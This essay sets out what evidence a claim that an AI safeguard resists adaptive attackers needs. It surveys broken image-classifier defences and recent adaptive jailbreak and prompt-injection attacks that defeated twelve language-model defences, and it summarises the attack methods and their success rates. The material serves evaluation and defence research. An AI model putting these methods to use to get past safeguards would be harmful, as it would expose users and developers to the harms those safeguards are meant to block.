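# What evidence should support a claim that an AI safeguard works against adaptive attackers

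## Safeguards, adaptive attackers and what a claim has to say

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. A model connected to other software can also work as an agent that browses websites, sends emails and runs programs for a user. A model that helps a scientist with vaccine research has learned biology that could also help someone modify a pathogen, and an agent that reads a person's email could forward it to a stranger. Developers usually combine several safeguards to block harmful behaviour while keeping the useful behaviour.

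Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Prompt-level defences are instructions or markers that a developer adds to the model's input, such as a repeat of the user's request after an external document. Permission rules limit what the system can do regardless of what text the model produces, for example by blocking network access or requiring a person's approval before code runs. Monitoring means keeping and reviewing records of use so that the developer can ban abusers or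 fix weaknesses afterwards.

The two main attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for a user, who is often the person harmed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two attacks by whose intent they violate, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The difference matters for testing because a jailbreaker can open an account and keep trying, while an injector may control only one web page and never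 see the model's reply.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, usually as a list of prompts that worked on some earlier model, and does not change in response to the safeguard. An adaptive attacker designs or tunes the attack using knowledge of the particular safeguard or of its responses. Suppose a filter blocks messages that contain certain phrases, and every prompt on an old public list happens to contain one. The filter will block the whole list, but an attacker who notices the pattern will write prompts without those phrases. Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker tries some inputs, scores the results and uses the scores to write better inputs. Attacks of this kind later defeated many published defences that had withstood static lists.

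Running a well-known attack program with its default settings does not make a test adaptive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that these programs were tuned against older defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly against a new one, even a weak one.

How much an attacker can adapt depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker can see everything about the model, including its internal numbers and how they change with the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some black-box services also return the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. This helps the attacker much more than text alone, so Nasr and colleagues count it as a separate level. Researchers have used these labels loosely, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes,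 so it is safer to state what the attacker could see. A system that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. For example, a tester might make 50 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, succeeding exactly once on 40 of the requests and never on the other 60. The attack success rate is then 0.8% of attempts (40 of 5,000) or 40% of requests (40 of 100). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first could think the safeguard is much stronger than a reader who sees only the second.

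### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about military ciphers, wrote that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows the method. Security then has to come from the key, which the users can change. Petitcolas, who has put Kerckhoffs's articles online, notes that the designer only has to treat the method as public, even if it is kept secret.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and let a developer keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system can't work it out. A random number that the system draws afresh for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because anyone can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got. The system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts in front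 of a conversation, also makes a poor secret. It is easy to replace, but NIST lists prompt extraction, or getting the model to reveal those instructions, as an attack in its own right.

Keeping a safeguard's workings secret can help, and NIST includes limits on public information among the measures that may make attacks harder. But when testers don't know how a filter works, their results reflect both the filter and its secrecy, and a single leak removes the secrecy.

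### Why a security claim differs from a performance claim

If a company says its speech recogniser gets 95% of words right, anyone can check by playing it a few thousand recordings and counting. This works because the claim is about an average, which a fair sample estimates well. But a claim that a safeguard stops jailbreaks is about every prompt an attacker might use. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that *no* attack works.

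The difference is easy to write down. For a harmful request $r$, let $A(r)$ be the set of all prompts available to the attacker, and let $h(p)$ be 1 if the system gives the harmful help in response to prompt $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. A test with $n$ sampled prompts measures

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i),$$

while the security claim is that

$$\max_{p \in A(r)} h(p) = 0.$$

If all $n$ prompts fail, the average is zero, but the maximum could still be 1 because a prompt that nobody sampled may work. (Real models answer with some randomness, so $h$ is a probability, but the problem is the same.) Nobody can test every prompt in $A(r)$ for a language model. Testers can search for the maximum, but the worst prompt they find gives only a lower bound on it, not an upper bound.

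Even extensive random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. That hardly matters for a speech recogniser, since ordinary users will almost never meet the failure either, but an attacker will deliberately search for it.

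A threat model sets the limits of the claim by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could simply rewrite the model. An attack from outside the stated limits may be useful research, but it does not count as breaking the defence. For example, someone who steals a model and retrains it to stop refusing has not refuted a claim about the filter on the company's website. People do disagree about where these limits lie, as they did over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

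### Herley's asymmetry

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a system cannot be shown to be secure by observation, even if a great many people attack it and none of them gets in. Watching a system fail shows that it is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because security is about what will happen later and the system may have a flaw that nobody has found. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes an image-cropping tool that Google released in 2018 with its Android 9 phone software. Researchers did not find until 2023, after five years of use, that the tool only marked part of a picture as cropped and left the data in the file, so anyone who had cropped a card number out of a photo might have shared the number anyway.

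Herley's more surprising conclusion is that the statement "you need measure X to be secure" is unfalsifiable. To refute it, someone would have to produce a system that is secure without X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, since the break-in might come tomorrow. By contrast, one successful attack on a system with X would refute the statement "X is enough to make you secure".

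As a result, people can always cite a new attack to justify adding a security measure, but they can never justify removing one. Herley calculates that someone who followed the advice to use a different password for every account would have to memorise 4,525 random bits for 100 accounts with passwords of moderate strength, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, describe the history of a related rule, that passwords should include capitals, digits and symbols. Experts recommended it in the late 1970s because they assumed it would push people towards random-looking strings. Hardly anyone checked this assumption for about three decades, and when researchers did, they found that the rule had no such effect.

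Claims about AI safeguards can be untestable in the same way. "No one should release an agent without an injection filter" may be good advice, but it can't be tested as a claim about what security requires. Critics of safeguards also make unfalsifiable claims, such as "Someone will jailbreak this model eventually." Herley shows that a prediction with no deadline can come true but can never be proved false.

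The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought the argument was only partly right. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), he accepted the asymmetry for ciphers, where the most anyone can say is that many clever people have spent many hours failing to break one. But he argued that people can still compare security measures by cost and effect and choose between them, even if doing so is "more of an art than a science". A reader of his blog went further, objecting that security is a spectrum and that the right question about a weak system is "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?"

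This seems right, and it doesn't undermine Herley's point, which already allowed for graded claims of the form "X improves security". The natural test is to compare people who use X with people who don't. If there is no difference, defenders of X have three excuses, each of which is sometimes true. X may be a backup, like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect it. Herley's remedy is to state beforehand the conditions under which X should make a visible difference, so that the absence of one would count against the claim. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because any attacker who fails can be called insufficiently motivated. Herley said much the same in the comments on Schneier's post, welcoming talk of outcomes and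 cost-effectiveness as long as an appeal to some unspecified determined attacker can't override it. So the spectrum view works once someone specifies the attacker, which also makes the claim testable.

Herley and van Oorschot, writing about security as a science, argue that confirming evidence is easy to find and that the claims that deserve most trust are those that have survived serious efforts to refute them. They apply this to mathematical proof as well. A proof gives certainty about a mathematical system and so leaves fewer things to doubt, but it cannot establish that the real system matches the mathematics. Böhme turns attempted refutation into a working method: find evidence against a system despite its defence, repair both, and start again.

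### The parts of a usable claim

A claim about a safeguard therefore has to be specific enough for somebody to prove it wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first turns a usage policy ("users are not allowed to…") into a requirement on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from…"), and specifies the attackers it is considering and its assumptions. Seven parts of a claim cover most of what a reader needs.

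The claim should specify the version of the system, including all its filters and settings. The Frontier Model Forum notes that components that work correctly in isolation can have weaknesses in combination. The claim should also specify the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, since a filter for weapons questions may do nothing about fraud. Finally, it should describe the attacker's knowledge and access.

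The claim should also state the attacker's budget in hours, money and computing power. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, however, rejects artificial limits on computing power. If one defence takes a second to break and another takes ten, it argues, the second is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could overcome it in a day. Both papers are about whether a defence works at all. A company deciding whether to release a product may reasonably care whether an attack takes an hour or a month, as long as it says which of these it has tested.

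The claim should also state what counts as failure. The developer might count a single harmful answer, or only a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works across most harmful requests in a domain. The claim also needs a figure for how much the safeguard hinders legitimate users, because a filter that blocks everything stops every jailbreak. The usual problem is over-refusal, where a model declines reasonable requests such as medical questions. Finally, the claim should state how long it is valid. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and an end date sets a day for checking the claim again.

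"Our filter stops jailbreaks" has none of these parts. With invented numbers, a company might replace it with this:

> From 1 March to 31 August, release 4.1 of our chat service, with its input and output filters on, will resist attempts to get instructions for making the nerve agents on our list. We assume the attacker has one ordinary paid account and a full description of how the filters work, cannot see the internals of the model or the filters, and spends at most 100 hours and $5,000. The safeguard fails if any such attacker finds a single jailbreak that gets correct and complete answers to five or more of our ten test questions. Over the same period, the filters will block fewer than 1 in 200 harmless requests.

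A tester who gets six answers after 80 hours has refuted this claim. A tester who needs 300 hours, or who gets only one answer, has found out something important but has not refuted it. A reader who thinks one answer is already too many should call the claim too weak rather than false. The claim also fails if the filters block 3% of harmless requests, regardless of what attackers achieve.

Better wording can't solve the problem that some failures go unreported. Herley's argument depends on people recognising a bad outcome when it happens. The owner of a raided bank account notices the missing money, but someone who has extracted weapons instructions from a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet. The company's claim could therefore be false by April and still appear true in August.

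Even in 100 hours, an attacker can choose among far more prompts than anyone could test, so people have to argue from partial evidence. They offer five main kinds. In a demonstration, someone builds an attack for the particular safeguard and tests whether it gets through. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test cases that the safeguard handles correctly. A red-team report records what happened when people or programs tried to find a system's weaknesses, ideally with the hours and money they spent. A formal proof shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Field data are records of incidents and misuse after release.

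## The case for adaptive attack as the test: broken image-classifier defences

Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr and other researchers think we should believe a defence works only after capable people have tried to break that particular defence and failed. Carlini and colleagues say the first to try should be its designers, who should work as hard as they can to show that the finished defence doesn't work. They give very little weight to a defence surviving attacks that nobody adapted to it, and they say evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend whatever time the best attack takes.

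A bug in an attack makes the defence look better, so nobody has much reason to look for it, as they would in most experiments, where a bug makes the results worse. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them. A reader who sees "all attacks failed" can't tell a strong defence from a faulty test unless somebody who wanted the attack to work has checked the test.

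Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020.

### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The studies mostly use three collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). In the usual threat model, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit is typically 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

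To find such a picture, attackers use the loss, a number $L$ that measures how wrong the classifier $f$ is about a picture $x$ whose true label is $y$. With white-box access they can compute the gradient of the loss, which tells them for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would make the classifier more wrong. They nudge all the pixels in the harmful direction, pull back any that have passed the limit, and repeat. One round of the most popular version, projected gradient descent (PGD), is

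$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ does the pulling back. This is like climbing a hill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot, and it works only if the slope underfoot says something about the hill.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A better attack can only lower it, so the accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure.

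### Ten detectors in 2017

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had gone badly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from the first seven papers on detecting them.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack, even though it was not designed to evade the detectors. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the examples that two simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner then used full knowledge of each detector to write attacks that evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only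 on simple datasets.

One failed defence relied on a real statistical difference between adversarial and genuine MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where the pixels of genuine digits are nearly always zero and attack programs leave faint traces. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker who knows about the border can leave those pixels unchanged.

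The detector that was hardest to defeat switches off random parts of the network, runs the picture many times and flags it if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that they had given the attack an objective that gradient methods couldn't optimise, wrote a new one that aimed to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. The successful attack needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10 (still invisible to people), and they called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

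They had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the designers had not released their code. A designer could therefore object that the rebuilt version was worse than the original.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 designers routinely tested their defences against gradient attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proof. They report that seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks that stayed within the designers' own limits broke six of the seven completely and the other partly (the attack succeeded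 on 45% of pictures).

A defence called thermometer encoding shows how this happens. With ten levels, it replaces a pixel brightness of 0.66 with the code 1111110000, which has one "1" for each tenth that the brightness has passed. Brightnesses of 0.61 and 0.69 get the same code. A very small change to a pixel therefore usually leaves the classifier's input the same, so an attack that uses such changes to work out whether to brighten or darken the pixel usually finds no direction. But raising a pixel from 0.69 to 0.71, which is well within the limit of 0.031, changes a digit of the code, and enough changed digits will still fool the classifier.

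The designers knew that ordinary PGD couldn't run on these codes, so they built their own attack, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced it to 0%. They ran the real encoding whenever they needed the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as though the staircase were a smooth ramp. The ramp's slope is slightly wrong at any given point, but over many rounds it leads in the right direction.

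Randomness can also hide the gradient. Another of the nine defences resized and padded each picture at random, so the gradient for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a broader attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. In a few defences, the picture passes through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the chain by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

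The 2018 paper lists five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some pictures.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

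Each of these should be impossible if the attacks are working. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, for instance, and an attacker with no limit can swap in a picture of something else. Sometimes the designers' own results already contained such a sign. When they combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples, they reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made using another model. The true accuracy turned out to be 30% or lower.

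It then became common to assume that a defence showing none of the five signs was free of the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes all five checks. They trained a classifier on 100 ImageNet categories with and without the noise. In one comparison, accuracy under PGD was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy dropped to 44.5%. The noise had appeared to raise accuracy under attack by about ten points but had actually lowered it by about six. The 2018 paper had warned that its list might not cover every case, so the mistake was made by the people who treated passing it as proof.

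### Thirteen defences in 2020

In response to the earlier studies, designers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and broke every one. They used only well-known tools, whereas the earlier studies had needed new techniques.

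| Defence | What the designers reported | What the new attack left |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |

(All three results are for CIFAR-10 with the usual limit.)

The Odds are Odd presents a detector that relies on adversarial examples being either unusually fragile or unusually confident. Its designers tested it against an attack that had beaten other randomised defences, but that attack still produced overconfident examples, so the detector caught them. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary picture of something else, leaving nothing unusual to detect. They repeatedly found that designers had reused an attack that was adaptive for an earlier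 defence without working out what it would take to beat their own.

The Error Correcting Codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when attackers could change every pixel by half the brightness scale. That is enough to turn any picture solid grey, so the figure couldn't be right. The designers had cited the same graph as evidence that they weren't obfuscating gradients. The false figure came from a numerically unstable series of logarithms at the end of the program, and most of the robustness disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues removed it.

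The designers of all but one defence acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of that one never replied. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

If white-box attackers are unrealistic, a defence that fails against them could still be useful against outsiders. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, several of them from the same thirteen, against attackers who could only query the system and had some of its training data. These attackers asked the defended classifier to label the data, trained a copy on its answers, and attacked the copy. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%, which Mahmood and colleagues call marginal. That improvement is arguably worth something against a casual attacker,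 but it is far less than most of the designers had claimed.

### Scoring each picture by its worst attack

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Designers should publish their code, report accuracy on ordinary pictures, check that doubling the number of attack rounds changes nothing, and raise the limit on how much an attack may alter a picture until accuracy reaches zero. They should also score each picture by the attack that damages it most, instead of reporting an average for each attack.

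The reason for scoring this way is easiest to see with two attacks and 100 pictures. Suppose that attack A fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 50 and attack B on pictures 51 to 100. A table of results would show 50% accuracy under A and 50% under B, and a designer might report the lower of the two, which is also 50%. But a real attacker can try both on every picture and will succeed on all of them, so the robust accuracy is 0%. If $c(x,a)$ is 1 when the classifier still gets picture $x$ right under attack $a$, and 0 when it doesn't, then

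$$\min_a \operatorname*{mean}_x c(x,a) = 0.5 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \operatorname*{mean}_x \min_a c(x,a) = 0.$$

The expression on the right can never be larger than the one on the left. The gap is often small in practice, as Carlini and colleagues concede, because the strongest attack usually succeeds on most of the pictures that the other attacks succeed on. The method still settles which defence is better when defence 1 does better against attack A and defence 2 does better against attack B.

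Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask readers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, didn't satisfy them all.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, and blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, which counts a defence as broken on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier, and the fourth uses random search instead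 of gradients.

The four attacks are deliberately different because a defence can defeat one of them by accident. For example, a very confident classifier can have a loss so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of the PGD versions therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on how large the classifier's scores are. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under ordinary PGD and 0.00% under this version.

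AutoAttack adapts to the responses of the model it is attacking, but nobody has designed it around the particular defence. Croce and Hein therefore recommend it as a minimum test and not as a final one. Their result for k-Winners Take All supports this. AutoAttack brought a version with adversarial training down to 18.5%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for that defence reached 0.16%. (The two groups may have tested different trained copies.)

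RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate, so that a stronger attack can correct the figure. Researchers still use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular response to the 2019 guidelines.

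### What survived

The clearest survivor is adversarial training. During training, the program repeatedly attacks its own classifier and then adjusts the classifier to get the attacked pictures right. Standard training chooses the network's internal numbers $\theta$ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training chooses them to make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y),$$

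where $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\epsilon$ is the limit for each pixel. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not get the CIFAR-10 classifier of Madry and colleagues below the accuracy its designers had claimed, about 47%. AutoAttack later took it from 47.04% to 44.04%, a loss of three points where many rivals lost thirty. The other ICLR defence that held up was a variant of adversarial training whose designers had claimed only about 16%, and at half the usual limit. Both sets of designers had attacked their own work properly and published unimpressive numbers, which may be the best predictor of survival in the whole record.

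Robust accuracy has risen a good deal since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the standing of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench as of July 2026:

| Pictures and pixel limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these remained the best listed results throughout 2025. Newer models that nobody has submitted may do better. The average for the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the same limit is 53.44%.

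Even the best of these classifiers fails by the standard of a security claim, since an attacker can make it mislabel about one CIFAR-10 picture in four. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of them right, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. The robustness covers only the kind of change that the classifier saw in training. According to the 2018 paper, training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection when attackers measure the size of a change differently.

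### How far the record generalises

Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed wholly or in part. Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple forecast from that record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Under this rule, the next defence has a chance of (2 + 1)/(32 + 2), or about 9%, of being as robust as its designers claim.

That forecast assumes the 32 defences are a fair sample, and in some ways they are. Nobody picked them for looking weak. The 2017 study covered the first papers on detection, the 2018 study covered every ICLR paper that met its criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defences they initially selected. Peer reviewers had accepted most of them. But Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defence for each idea and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another. This favours new mechanisms over small improvements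 to defences that already work.

Croce and Hein's broader sample looks much less bleak. They ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from recent defence papers. Accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, but only 13 lost more than 10 points, and the median loss works out at about 4 points. On this evidence, roughly three in four defences came close to their claims. That estimate is probably too generous, since AutoAttack is only a minimum test and tailored attacks would have reduced the accuracy of some of the 49 further.

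So the chance that a new defence holds up is somewhere between one in ten and three in four, a range too wide to be much use without knowing what kind of defence it is. The most robust models in Croce and Hein's sample were all variations on adversarial training, and most lost only a few points. A defence that adds a new mechanism and reports far better results than adversarial training belongs with the 30 failures. When one group of designers reported beating a leading adversarially trained model, Tramèr and colleagues took the result as a sign that the attacks hadn't finished running.

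Designers' own adaptive tests are very weak evidence that a defence works. Almost all of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed such tests. Designers rarely publish a defence they have just broken, so nearly every published defence will have passed, whether or not it works. A failed attack by outsiders is stronger evidence, because outsiders gain from succeeding. Outsiders rarely try, though. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten proposing new ones. Outsiders may also spend little of their time on the testing itself. For the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing their security.

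The record therefore strongly supports the rule that nobody should trust a new kind of defence because of static tests or its designers' word. The rule that a defence deserves trust once capable people have tried and failed to break it is harder to apply, because "capable people" is as hard to define as the "sufficiently motivated attacker" that Herley objected to. Adversarial training has earned some trust because several teams with a record of breaking defences attacked it, published their methods and lowered its measured accuracy under attack by only a few points. For a defence without that history, a reader needs to know who attacked it, what they knew and how long they spent.

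## Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

When researchers turned to defending language models, most of them went back to static tests or ran stock attack programs without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, call this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped to break the image classifiers. In October 2025 the group published attacks on twelve language-model defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

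### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences use prompting. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has tuned to block known jailbreaks. The training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks. The filtering defences are four safety classifiers: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, the academic PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor.

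Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs make the same tool calls (actions such as sending an email), the instruction to make them probably came from a document rather than from the user.

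For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used gradients, which need white-box access, only against RPO, and used reinforcement learning against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. In each reinforcement learning session, an attacker model made five attempts and received the response and a score after each. The researchers trained this model on 32 sessions per test case. The scores used the probabilities the defended model assigned to its words, so this attack relied on more than the model's text output.

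Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defences with a search attack, in which one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search used up to 800 queries per case and needed only black-box access, although it also received the filters' confidence scores. They also tested all eight against human attackers, whom they recruited through a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

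The search ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does a user's task while reading material that contains an attacker's task. In the table, the success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Family | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
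| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

(The 2% is the figure that Meta-SecAlign's designers published. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack rates themselves. The last three rows are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Reinforcement-learning attacks did at least as well. They got harmful answers to 98% of test requests from a model defended with RPO and 100% from one defended with Circuit Breakers, and they beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues had earlier bypassed eight injection defences, each more than half the time.

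Some of the defences did little even against the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 30% of cases with no defence, 28% with Spotlighting, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. With Spotlighting, the fixed attack's success rate was as low as 1% only on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, and the search succeeded in 99% of cases there.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no added defence. The search worked in 75% of cases with no added defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test one.

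### Why a fixed list misses these attacks

A fixed list of attack prompts amounts to the first pass of an attack loop, before the attacker has learned anything. The attack on Data Sentinel began with simple prompts that failed immediately, so a test using only those prompts would have given the defence a perfect score. Midway through training, the attacker model found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

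In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from later attempts. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacker model tries to make a defender model break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the reply to each attempt, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three commercial models played both roles in 945 contests.

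| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

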